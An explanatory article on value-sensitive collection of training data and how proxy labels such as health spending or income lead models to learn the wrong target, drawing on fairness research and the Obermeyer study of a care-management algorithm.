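# Value-sensitive collection of training data, and how proxy variables give AI models the wrong target

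## What does a model take from its training data, and where do values enter?

Training data are the examples from which a machine-learning model learns to make predictions or to produce new text, images and sound. They may be hospital bills, loan records, photographs or web pages. A model is, roughly, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers until the function's output fits the examples. Much of what the finished model does well or badly depends on what the examples contain.

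People decide what goes into training data. They pick the records, choose which column the model should predict, remove entries that look wrong, and decide whether to ask the people in the data for permission. Value-sensitive data collection means treating these choices as ethical as well as technical, and making them with the affected people in mind. A recurring failure is that the records lack what people want to know, so a collector substitutes something the records do contain, and the model learns to predict the substitute. For example, an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care predicted medical spending, when its users wanted to know about medical need.

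### Features, label, target and proxy

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) describes a hypothetical lender that wants software to help it decide on loan applications. The lender's team collects past applicants' debt history, number of credit cards, income, and occupation. These inputs are called *features*. The team also has to choose what the model will predict, called the *label*, and it chooses whether each person repaid an earlier loan. Training compares the model's prediction for each past applicant with the recorded answer and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. If the team has records on 1,000 people, it might train on 600, use 100 to choose between versions of the model, and hold back 300 for a final test. The finished model takes a new applicant's features and returns a score between 0 and 1, and the lender decides how high a score an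 applicant needs to get a loan.

The *target* is what the lender wants to know, namely whether this applicant would repay this loan if the bank granted it. No record contains the answer, because the event is in the future. Past records are also incomplete, since people whom the bank turned away never had the chance to repay. The label is therefore a *proxy*, a recorded variable used in place of the target. How good a proxy it is depends on details that aren't in the column heading. For example, a borrower who repaid a small car loan in a good year may still default on a mortgage in a recession. Suresh and Guttag mention another label the team could choose, whether the person received a loan. A model trained on that label would learn to predict loan officers' past decisions rather than whether borrowers repay.

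Features can be proxies too. Income often stands in for the ability to repay, although two people on the same salary may have very different rents. Suresh and Guttag's own case is creditworthiness, an abstract quality (they call it a construct) that lenders replace with a credit score. They name three ways in which such a stand-in goes wrong, and each has a version at the bank:

- The proxy may be too simple. A yes-or-no entry for "repaid" puts a borrower who missed the last payment together with one who never made any.
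- The method of measurement may differ between groups. If the bank reviews one branch's accounts monthly and another's once a year, it will find more late payments at the first.
- The accuracy of measurement may differ between groups, as when a credit bureau's files on recent immigrants have more gaps than its files on everyone else.

Lawyers and fairness researchers also use "proxy" for a feature that reveals a protected trait, as a postcode can reveal race. That is a separate problem, because a postcode can be a proxy for race even in a model whose label matches its target perfectly.

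### Models that predict and models that generate

The loan model is *discriminative*. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) defines a discriminative model as one that learns p(y | x), the probability of a label y given features x. It defines a *generative* model as one that learns p(x), the distribution of the examples, or p(x, y), the distribution of examples and labels together. A generative model can draw new examples from the distribution it learns.

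Suppose that 85 per cent of past borrowers with a certain income and two credit cards repaid. Then p(y | x) is 0.85 when y is "repaid" and x is those features, and a well-trained model returns a score close to that. The model doesn't need to represent how common such borrowers are, or how income and number of credit cards are related. *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) describes conventional learning of this kind as aiming to predict one specified quantity accurately, rather than to account fully for how the data arose.

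A generative model aims at just such an account. The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) states the task as producing further samples that follow the same distribution as the data, when all anyone has is a finite set of examples. Give such a model 10,000 letters from loan applicants and it will write new letters. Language models do so one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. They rest on an identity that splits the probability of a whole text into a chain:

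p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

*Generative Models* (2026) describes how training then raises the probability that a model in this family assigns to each actual token, given the tokens before it. When a user types a prompt, the model samples from the distribution of texts given that prompt.

The choices that matter most when collecting data differ between the two kinds of model. In a discriminative model, the choice of label determines what the model learns to predict. If the label changes from "repaid" to "received a loan", the model learns to predict who gets a loan instead of who repays one, even if the applicants and features stay the same. The choice of applicants still matters because it determines which kinds of people the model predicts accurately for, but adding more applicants does not change what it predicts.

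In the first stage of training a language model, by contrast, nobody picks a label column. The model learns to predict each token in turn, and the text supplies the answer. The collector picks the documents, and that choice determines what the model learns. If nine in ten of the letters are in English, about nine in ten letters generated by a well-fitted model will be in English. If the bank kept only the letters of successful applicants, the model will write like a successful applicant. Even a seemingly routine rule, such as discarding letters with spelling mistakes, removes a way of writing, and the people who write that way, from the distribution.

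The division is not strict. A model of p(x, y) can also predict y from x, since p(y | x) = p(x, y) / p(x). Developers of language models also commonly add a later stage of training on *preference data*, records of which of several outputs people chose, and these choices serve as labels.

### The decisions a collector makes

Suresh and Guttag trace harm to seven points in the life of a machine-learning system. They dislike the common remark that "data is biased" because it treats data as a finished object and leaves out the process that produced it.

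*Historical bias* is present even when sampling and measurement are perfect, because the data describe an unjust world. For example, accurate records from a town whose banks refused credit to women would reflect that refusal. *Representation bias* arises when the sample underrepresents part of the population, and *measurement bias* when features or labels are poor proxies for what they are supposed to measure. Modelling choices can introduce *aggregation bias*, which comes from fitting one model to groups in which the features relate differently to the label, and *learning bias*, which comes from a training objective that widens gaps in performance. *Evaluation bias* arises when the test data do not represent the people the model will be used on, and *deployment bias* when people use the model for a problem other than the one it was built to solve.

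The framework's formal version explains why collecting more data so often fails to fix a model. Let X and Y be the features and the outcome one would ideally know, and X′ and Y′ the recorded versions. A sampling step, s, decides which people enter the dataset. Two measuring steps, r and t, turn X into X′ and Y into Y′. The ideal model maps X to Y, but training can only produce a map from X′ to Y′. Collecting more records changes s but not t. So if the bank has few files on young borrowers, adding more will help. But if the label is a branch manager's old rating of each applicant, and managers marked women down, the bank can double the number of women in the data and the model will still learn to mark them down.

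Whoever collects the data makes seven decisions, roughly in the order below. Each affects more than one value, but the table names only one. The last column gives a harm that a careless choice allows, using Suresh and Guttag's terms.

| Decision | At the bank | A value at stake | Harm it can let in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Cut losses, or widen access to credit? | Human welfare | Deployment bias |
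| Target | Will the applicant repay, or bring in profit? | Fairness | Measurement bias |
| Population | All adults in the state, or past applicants only? | Inclusion | Representation bias |
| Source | The bank's own files, a credit bureau, or a survey? | Informed consent | Historical bias |
| Labelling | Who sorts the unclear cases, and at what pay? | Just treatment of workers | Measurement bias |
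| Filtering | Drop people with no credit history, or keep them? | Equal treatment | Representation bias |
| Documentation | Does anyone write down that refused applicants are missing? | Accountability | Evaluation bias |

Choices in the early rows constrain the later ones. Repayment and profit are similar targets, but they would rank applicants differently, because a customer who pays late and owes fees can earn the bank more than one who pays on time. Careful labelling afterwards cannot undo the choice between them. The last row takes little effort to get right but is easy to skip. It is usually handled with a datasheet, a structured record of why and how a dataset was made, what it contains and what it should not be used for.

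### Value sensitive design

A collector who accepts that these choices carry values needs a way to find out whose values they are. Value sensitive design is a method for doing that with any technology. In *Value Sensitive Design*, Friedman and Hendry (2019) trace the method to a 1992 paper by Batya Friedman and the psychologist Peter Kahn on human agency and responsible computer design, and its name to a 1996 article by Friedman. The book's working definition of a value is "what is important to people in their lives", with the emphasis on ethics and morality.

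When the method began, designers spoke mostly of "users". Friedman and Hendry speak instead of *direct stakeholders*, who interact with a system, and *indirect stakeholders*, who are affected by it without interacting with it. With hospital records, doctors and nurses are direct stakeholders and patients are indirect ones. At the bank, the loan officer who reads the score is a direct stakeholder. The applicant who is only told the decision is an indirect one, as are the past borrowers whose files trained the model. Friedman and Hendry call this last role the "human data point", a person whom a system records and who has no direct access to it. The terms describe roles, so a loan officer who applies for a mortgage at another bank becomes an indirect stakeholder there.

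The things these people value can conflict. Rent and telephone records might let the lender approve someone with no credit history, but they would also reveal more of that person's private life. Friedman and Hendry call this a *value tension*. They prefer the term to "trade-off", which leads designers to assume that they must give up one value for another. The lender might, for example, make sharing rent records optional. That would ease the tension without removing it, because an applicant who can't get a loan any other way has little choice but to share them.

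The work itself takes the form of three kinds of investigation, which Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, set out:

- *Conceptual* investigations ask who the stakeholders are, which values the system touches and what those values mean. At the bank, someone would have to say what counts as consent to the reuse of a loan file.
- *Empirical* investigations use interviews, surveys, observation and experiments to learn how people understand and rank those values, and whether they act as they say. The bank would talk to applicants, including ones it refused.
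- *Technical* investigations ask which properties of the technology support or hinder a value. Can the bank's database delete one borrower's record on request?

A team can start with any of the three and normally goes through them more than once. In an early project on browser cookies, the small files websites use to recognise returning visitors, researchers first broke informed consent into disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then checked five years of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer against those criteria, and found that in 1999 the browsers still accepted every cookie by default. Only while redesigning a browser did they learn from their evaluations that their definition was incomplete. They added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, because people who face too many requests stop reading them.

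### Which values should prevail?

A team can do all of this and still not know which value should take priority. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected in 2010 that the method cannot separate genuine moral values from people's "preferences, wishes, and whims". In *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018) add that research can establish that people hold a value, but it does not follow that they ought to hold it. A method that takes its norms from what stakeholders say risks making that inference. If a survey found that 80 per cent of applicants would hand over their bank statements for a faster decision, the finding would not settle whether the lender may demand statements from the other 20 per cent.

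Jacobs and Huldtgren's remedy is to add an ethical theory of the middle range. They argue that Kant's categorical imperative and the principle of utility are too abstract to decide most design questions, and that judging case by case hides the principle that links one case to the next. Mid-level principles, such as respect for autonomy in medical ethics, are specific enough to guide action, and people who disagree about the foundations of morality can often agree on them. They acknowledge that people rank and balance such principles differently, and that it is unclear how to justify one ranking over another.

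Friedman and Hendry answer that the openness is deliberate. A project can bring its own ethical theory, as Aimee van Wynsberghe brought care ethics to the design of care robots. They also deny that the method is neutral. They think that having to consider indirect stakeholders and deal openly with value tensions nudges designers towards well-being, dignity and justice. They concede that their account of stakeholders gives no principled way to weigh one party's interests against another's. *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021) lists the role of ethical theory among the method's open questions. The dispute has carried over to AI. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, from February 2026, acknowledges that the openness makes the method adaptable but criticises it for leaving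 scope and methods to each researcher's interpretation.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Jacobs and Huldtgren would let practitioners choose their own theory, and Friedman and Hendry welcome those who bring one. They differ on whether a project may proceed without a theory. Jacobs and Huldtgren have the better case, at least for data collection. A lender that states no principle still acts on one when it decides whether to demand the bank statements, and an applicant who objects has no written principle to challenge.

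## How does training on a proxy make a model learn the wrong target?

A lender that has chosen a target still has to train its model on a label, and training corrects the model only when its prediction differs from the label. If the label differs from the target by an amount that depends on who the applicant is, the model learns that difference too.

### What the best possible model predicts

Let Y* be the target, Y the label and X the features. (Suresh and Guttag write the target as Y and the label as Y′.) Y* and Y need to be in the same units, such as dollars, so that their difference is meaningful.

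Training on a numerical label usually penalises the squared difference between prediction and label. A model gives everyone with the same features x the same prediction r. The average squared error for these people is the variance of their labels plus (E[Y | X = x] − r)², where E[Y | X = x] is their average label. The variance doesn't depend on r, so the best prediction is the average label. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, calls the average label, as a function of the features, the optimal score. For a yes-or-no label, it is the share of people with those features whose label is yes.

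Each person's label is the target plus a gap, Y = Y* + (Y − Y*), and averages add up in the same way:

E[Y | X] = E[Y* | X] + E[Y − Y* | X]

The first term on the right is what the lender wants. The second is the average gap between label and target among people with the same features. When this gap isn't zero, the labels differ systematically from the target, which is called *label bias*.

Now let f(X) be the model that comes out of training on n rows. Its distance from what the lender wants has two parts:

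f(X) − E[Y* | X] = (f(X) − E[Y | X]) + E[Y − Y* | X]

The part in brackets is estimation error, which shrinks as n grows if the model is flexible enough to fit the pattern. The last term doesn't depend on n, so a lender that goes from 10,000 files to 10 million gets a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

Only some errors in the labels do this damage. If clerks recording what borrowers owe overstate debts as much as they understate them, whoever the borrower is, the errors average to zero at every value of X and the last term vanishes. If every clerk adds a $100 fee to every record, the term is a constant 100, which raises every prediction equally and doesn't change the ranking of borrowers. But if only one branch adds the fee, a model whose features include the branch, or anything correlated with it, will rank that branch's customers as deeper in debt than they are.

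With yes-or-no labels, even careless errors can bias the predictions. Suppose clerks flip one label in ten at random. Among borrowers with a 95 per cent chance of repaying, the share labelled "repaid" falls to 86 per cent, because there are far more yeses to flip than noes. The flips pull every score towards one half. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which treats human labelling as a form of measurement, cites a more general finding by Gruber and colleagues (2023) that errors can bias a trained model even when they are random at the individual level. The scores still rank borrowers in the same order if the error rate is below one half and the same for everyone, but the order can change if the rate differs between groups.

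### Income in place of skill

Suppose a recruiter wants skilled people and has records of income. Skill follows a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 10 in each of two groups, A and B. Employers pay $1,000 per point of skill, but pay members of group B $8,000 less than members of group A with equal skill. The recruiter trains a model to predict income and selects everyone whose predicted income is at least $50,000, the income of a person of average skill in group A.

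If we put the target in dollars by valuing each point of skill at $1,000, the gap Y − Y* is zero for everyone in A and −$8,000 for everyone in B. We also assume that the features let the model predict every income exactly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean skill | 50 | 50 |
| Mean income | $50,000 | $42,000 |
| Skill a person needs to be selected | 50 | 58 |
| Share selected | 50% | 21% |
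| Mean skill of those selected | 58.0 | 63.7 |

A skill of 58 is 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, and about 21 per cent of a normal distribution lies above that point. Out of 1,000 people in group B, 500 have a skill of 50 or more. The model selects 212 of them and rejects the other 288, whom it would have selected if they had been in group A.

At the same predicted income, people in B have eight more points of skill than people in A. The recruiter's usual checks would not reveal this, because the model predicts its label, income, without error. It is also *calibrated* in both groups, meaning that predicted and actual incomes agree at each level of the prediction. For example, people in B with a predicted income of $45,000 do earn $45,000.

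*Classification* states that the optimal score is calibrated for any group that the features identify. It also reports on an ordinary model trained to predict income from US census data for California, Texas and Florida. The model's scores were close to calibrated for each of the three largest racial groups, though nobody had adjusted the training for this. Training tends to produce calibration within each group whatever the label measures, so such calibration is weak evidence of fairness when the label is in doubt. Accuracy on held-back records does not test the target itself, but other tests are designed to, such as the one in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026).

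Studying the same records more closely would not reveal the problem to the recruiter either. The records would be the same if employers paid both groups equally and members of B had eight fewer points of skill than members of A with matching features. The data determine the sum E[Y | X] but not how it splits into its two terms. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) faces this limit with a method that models the biasing process during training. In one example, a lender refuses 10 per cent of the people in poor neighbourhoods who could repay. If the software has to learn both the rate of bias and the classifier from biased labels, many different classifiers fit equally well, and some of them are biased. The rate therefore has to come from knowledge of the domain or from a small sample with both biased and unbiased labels.

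A model can also treat two groups differently even when its labels are sound. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) considers models that score job applicants. If women do more public service, and public service matters for the job but is missing from the features, then features that vary with gender will act as substitutes for it. The paper finds that this often looks the same as label bias in practice. A gap between groups in a model's scores is a reason to examine the labels, but not proof that they are biased.

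### Why deleting the group variable fails

An obvious fix is to delete the column that records whether someone belongs to A or B. Suppose the groups are the same size, and the remaining features reveal a person's skill but nothing about their group. The model then spreads the pay penalty evenly, so it predicts $4,000 less than each person's skill is worth. In this special case, deletion makes the selection rates equal, at about 34 per cent of each group, but the cut-off is now a skill of 54, which is too strict for everybody.

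Adding occupation to the features brings back most of the gap. Nine in ten members of B work in care jobs and one in ten in offices, and for members of A it is the reverse. In this example, occupation itself has no effect on skill or pay, but it still improves the model's predictions because a care worker is probably a member of B and so probably earns less. The model's pay predictions fall below the value of a worker's skill by $7,200 for care workers and $800 for office workers. The recruiter then selects about 44 per cent of A and 26 per cent of B, and the few members of A who work in care now share the penalty. Adding postcode or school would bring the figures closer to the original 50 and 21 per cent.

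*Classification* argues that the group variable is usually redundant in large datasets. Visiting Pinterest was only slightly correlated with being female, but a whole browsing history contains many such weak signals, and together they can identify gender fairly accurately. Even photographs of the retina predict gender very well. When developers delete the variable, the model learns essentially the same function from the information in other columns. The course book *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning* adds that a team can't always foresee which combinations of features will substitute for the deleted variable. Leaving features out can reduce the harm under some conditions, but the label still contains the $8,000 penalty, and training still rewards the model for predicting it.

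### Five sources of error in a label

In the income example, everyone's income is recorded, and the only problem is that income is an inaccurate measure of skill. Labels often have other problems because earlier decisions shaped them. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses causal diagrams to distinguish five sources of what it calls target variable bias.

Their main division is between outcomes that the decision changes and outcomes that it doesn't. If a model estimates the nutritional content of a meal, using the estimate doesn't change the meal. Bail is different, because releasing or detaining a defendant affects whether that person can be arrested again. Decisions about loans and medical treatment also change outcomes. Outcome measurement error can affect both kinds of task, but the other four sources arise only where decisions change outcomes.

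- *Outcome measurement error* is a systematic difference between the target and its recorded stand-in. Courts record re-arrest, while a judge wants to know about reoffending. Someone who commits a crime and escapes the police counts as a success.
- *Intervention effects* arise when past decisions altered the outcomes now in the data. Suppose that, of 100 pupils with similar marks, 60 would fail without tutoring. The school tutors them all and 20 fail. A model trained on the results puts their risk at 20 per cent, and a school that relied on it might stop tutoring them.
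- *Selective labels* arise when an outcome exists only for people who received one of the possible decisions. Courts can observe re-arrest during release on bail only for defendants whom a judge released.
- *Selection bias* arises when people's characteristics influenced the earlier decisions, so that some groups are over- or underrepresented among the labelled cases. Models that predict re-arrest have performed worse for groups whom judges more often denied bail.
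- *Confounding* arises when something missing from the data influenced both the past decision and the outcome. A social worker may learn on the telephone that a violent relative has moved in with a family. That makes an investigation more likely and also raises the risk to the child, but the model's features don't include it.

These problems compound one another. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files, but the judge learns in court that half of them have relatives to stay with. If released, 10 per cent of that half would be re-arrested, compared with 40 per cent of the others. The judge releases only the defendants with relatives. A model trained on the outcomes learns that a defendant with this file has a 10 per cent risk, although 25 per cent would be re-arrested if all 100 were released. More files from the same judge would not correct the estimate.

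The health-spending algorithm is an example of outcome measurement error. Treatment can add an intervention effect. Guerdan and colleagues point out that enrolling a patient in a treatment programme can raise costs while improving health. They argue that every model used to support decisions includes an assumption about how the label, Y, relates to the target, Y*. Developers can't learn that relation from the data in the ordinary way because the data don't include Y*, and they often leave the assumption unstated. The published methods that Guerdan and colleagues reviewed included five for combining human and machine judgement, and all five treated the label and the target as the same thing.

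### When no better label exists

Tal (2023) argues in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* that some of a model's error would remain even if every label were correct.

The leading case dates from 1995, when Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was on a team building models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The label was whether the patient died. A neural network did well, with an AUC of 0.86, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor 86 per cent of the time. But a rule-learning program trained on the same data produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The likely explanation, according to doctors, was that they often sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive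 care, where aggressive treatment lowered their death rate. If a hospital had used a model that had learned this rule to decide on admissions, it would have given asthmatics low priority for the care that kept them alive.

The death counts were accurate, but the doctors wanted a *counterfactual* value, one that holds under conditions other than the actual ones. They wanted to know each patient's risk of death if all patients received the same care. No hospital has recorded this risk, because none treats all patients alike. Tal calls this mismatch target specification bias and distinguishes it from proxy bias, in which the label and the target are different kinds of property, such as spending and illness. Replacing spending with a measure of illness would remove the proxy bias, but it would still leave a gap between how ill patients became under unequal care and how ill they would have become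 under equal care.

To deal with this, Tal looks to metrology, the science of measurement. The definition of the second refers to a caesium atom free of all outside influence, which no laboratory has. So physicists estimate how far each atomic clock departs from the ideal and report the remaining uncertainty. Tal wants developers of medical models to do the same, and to report accuracy relative to the target as doctors define it. By that standard, a correction that raises the risk scores of asthmatics makes the model more accurate, even though the scores then match recorded deaths less closely.

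Tal rejects the view that machine learning is meant to predict what actually happens and that a model which does so is accurate. According to Tal, this view confuses the labels a perfect dataset would have with the variable that decision-makers care about. This reply holds for models that guide treatment, but not for every use of the same records. For example, a hospital that wants to forecast next month's deaths under its current practices should use actual deaths as its label.

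The problem is also harder to fix in some fields than in others. To observe pneumonia deaths under equal care, a hospital would have to withhold special treatment from asthmatics, which Tal rightly rules out. A bank can more easily get labels for the outcome it cares about, which is whether the applicants it normally refuses would repay a loan. It can approve a random sample of them, see who repays, and accept the losses. Tal's argument is therefore strongest where people received different treatment for good reasons.

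### Two meanings of "proxy"

Income is a proxy for the recruiter's target, while occupation is a proxy for group, which might be a protected trait such as race. Much of the literature on "proxy discrimination" covers only proxies that reveal a protected trait. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) gives the example of a parole board whose records show who was reconvicted but not who reoffended. Tschantz grants that using reconviction could be called "proxying", but sets it aside to study features such as postcode.

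Prince and Schwarcz (2023) define proxy discrimination in a way suited to law, as a practice that is neutral on its face but useful to the firm at least partly because it disproportionately harms a protected group. The firm need not intend this or even know about it. The recruiter's use of occupation fits this definition if the groups are protected, because occupation helps to predict income only by revealing who belongs to the group that employers underpay. If the recruiter could correct the label by training on skill instead of income, occupation would become useless to the model, since the other features already reveal skill.

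Training on a proxy doesn't always make a model learn the wrong target. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission about Evolv, a company whose software predicted which employees would leave their jobs. It found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors. Because American cities are segregated, distance can also be highly correlated with race, and Evolv removed it for that reason. Distance would have predicted departures just as well if the labels recording who left and who stayed were perfectly accurate, so changing them would not have helped. Barocas and Selbst describe such models as "too good" rather than not good enough, and they see no obvious way to decide how strong a correlation with a protected trait must be to be worrisome. A different label is the remedy when the label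 is a poor stand-in for the target, but a case like Evolv's requires a judgement about which accurate predictors an employer may use.

### How teams come to choose proxies

Teams rarely intend to predict the wrong thing. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), an essay on American employment law, traces much of this error to how the problem is defined. An employer may want "good" employees, but a model needs a measurable target, and reasonable people will disagree about what to measure. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) gives the example of an employer who wants personable sales staff but settles for predicting sales figures because they are easier to monitor.

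They draw on the essay to identify three ways the choice can disadvantage a group. First, the chosen quality may be more common in some groups than in others. Choosing it can still be defensible, but not if another choice would serve the business as well and exclude fewer people. Second, the records may measure the quality less accurately for some groups, as arrest records do for crime. The test data usually contain the same errors, so the performance figures look fine. Third, the available features may predict the quality less well for some groups than for others.

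To see how such choices come about, one of the two authors worked for six months as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company and conducted more than 50 interviews. A subsidiary, which the paper calls CarCorp, collected details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car and sold these "leads" to dealers. Its managers wanted to improve the leads' quality so that dealers would keep buying them.

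The business team agreed that a good lead was one a dealer could finance. Since dealers had different rules, the task became matching each person to the dealer most likely to finance them. But few dealers shared their decisions with CarCorp, and the data scientists judged that there was too little data to learn from. The team turned to credit scores, which it had for about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges, such as 476 to 525, that varied by supplier. The business analysts then suggested, based on market research and word of mouth, that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of getting financed, so the team simplified the task to predicting whether someone's score was above 500.

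The project ended up relying on a chain of proxies. A score above 500 stood in for a dealer's decision, which stood in for whether the person could get finance, which stood in for the quality of the lead. Each substitution made sense to the people involved. In terms of the decomposition, however, each could also add a gap between label and target, and nothing ensures that the gaps cancel out. The project failed for a more mundane reason. The company halted it because many leads fell in the range that straddled 500, where the models did little better than chance.

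The two versions of the task would have treated borrowers differently. Matching gives people with very low scores some chance of reaching a willing dealer, but it reproduces any prejudices in the dealers' past decisions. The cut-off at 500 excludes everyone below it, but it might send dealers the kinds of customers they had previously turned away. Passi and Barocas don't think either version is plainly fairer. They also report that the team never explicitly discussed the ethics and chose based on the cost of data and the demands of the business.

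This is one project at one company, though the paper reports similar dynamics in several others. A later study, *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), gives a somewhat kinder picture. It draws on interviews with 15 data scientists in education and healthcare, recruited through the researchers' professional networks. They did worry about validity, meaning whether the label captures the intended concept, but they weighed it against predictive performance, simplicity, cost, and how easily a definition would carry over to other places. One, building a mathematics tutoring platform, chose an imperfect workaround over extra tests because tests would take time from pupils and the stakes were low. That seems reasonable, and it suggests that a proxy can result from concern for the people in the data as well as from neglect.

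Some participants based their choices on earlier work. One proposed predicting whether university applicants would later achieve a grade average above 3.0, because other teams working on admissions had done so. Another used the most common accuracy measure in essay-scoring research, and found that the resulting model never gave the top mark. Pupils kept rewriting their essays, some of them dozens of times, to try to get that mark.

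Several interview participants were also stricter about predictive performance than about validity. They had hard cut-offs for performance, and one used an AUC of 0.7 to decide whether to go ahead with a project. No single number measures validity, and they would accept a less valid label if it made the project simpler or cheaper. A team following these rules would drop a model that predicted skill with an AUC of 0.65 and keep the recruiter's model, which predicts income.

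## What happened when health spending stood in for health need?

The recruiter is invented, but many American health systems have ranked patients with a model that had the same fault. These systems run care-management programmes that give people with complex illnesses help from dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so software helps to choose who gets one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products. It cites industry estimates that health systems and insurers apply such tools to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The paper doesn't name the product, but Government Technology identified it as UnitedHealth Group's Impact Pro.

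Researchers outside a company can rarely see how its model works, but here they had the features, the label, the scores and the patients' later health records, all from one large academic hospital. The main sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015, all of them insured. The software automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. If the score was above the 55th, it sent the patient's primary care doctor information and a prompt to consider enrolment.

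The features came from the previous year's insurance claims. They included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, but not race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

*Measurement and Fairness* (2019) sets out two assumptions that connect that label to who would benefit most from the programme, which is what a health system wants to know. The first is that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and the second is that those patients cost the most. Under these assumptions, a health system can replace a question nobody can answer from records with a routine prediction of next year's bills from last year's.

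### Equal costs, unequal illness

The model predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. Among patients in the top 5 per cent of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. A hospital that checked the calibration of these cost predictions by race would have found almost nothing wrong.

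Black patients were sicker on average than White patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile of risk, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Measurements of blood pressure, blood sugar, cholesterol, kidney function and anaemia also showed worse health among Black patients. At a given score, their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. From earlier trials and long-term studies, Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that these gaps imply differences in mortality of 7.6 and 30 per cent respectively.

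Both results can be true because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Black patients cost, on average, $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. This difference separates the label (spending) from the target (health need), as the $8,000 pay penalty does in the recruiter's data. Leaving race out of the features did not help, because they still included patients' past costs and procedures.

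Average spending in the sample was higher for Black patients than for White patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because Black patients were sicker. But spending on Black patients was lower than spending on equally ill White patients, a shortfall that a simple comparison of averages would have hidden.

Lack of insurance can't explain the $1,801 gap. The paper points instead to obstacles such as transport, inflexible jobs and child care, and to the relationship between patients and doctors. It cites a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors and found that those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. Spending on Black patients was lower for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher for emergency visits and dialysis.

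To measure the health gap's effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a ranking without it. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically identified for enrolment from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation uses the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which can't be known in advance. The 46.5 per cent figure therefore measures the disparity, and a retrained model would probably fall short of it.

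### Three labels, one training method

The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's own data, leaving out race and changing only the label between models. One model predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the last predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The researchers held back a third of the data for testing, and the table describes the patients in that third whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

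| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicted its own label best, but none did badly on the others. The largest difference in performance was 4.4 percentage points, while the Black share of the group varied by 12.6 points. This is the paper's clearest evidence that the label caused the disparity, because the patients, features and training method stayed the same.

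How much the loss of accuracy matters depends on what the model is for. The patients chosen by the chronic-conditions model account for about a quarter less spending than those chosen by the total-cost model, which would matter to an insurer drawing up a budget. But the programme works mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. The patients chosen by the chronic-conditions model account for 18.2 per cent of avoidable costs, compared with 18.7 per cent for those chosen by the total-cost model. A hospital that switched to the chronic-conditions model would therefore give up very little of the spending it could hope to prevent, and would nearly double the Black share of the group.

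Mullainathan (2021) calls the label the proximal cause of the bias and treats the choice of cost over health as the deeper one. Developers chose total cost partly for convenience, since insurance claims record costs accurately and in full, whereas health has many dimensions and no single measure. Industry practice also pushed them towards cost. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used algorithms in 2016, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. A model trained to predict illness would probably have scored worse on that test than its competitors.

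### The manufacturer's replication and the doctors' decisions

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the model's target, future cost, with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, and kept the same features and training process. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84 per cent. Some reduction was to be expected, because the new label included health and the test measured health, but the change required no new statistical technique or additional patients.

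Singh and Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, found a similar bias in care-management models they trained on a nationally representative American survey, so the pattern extends beyond one company's customers.

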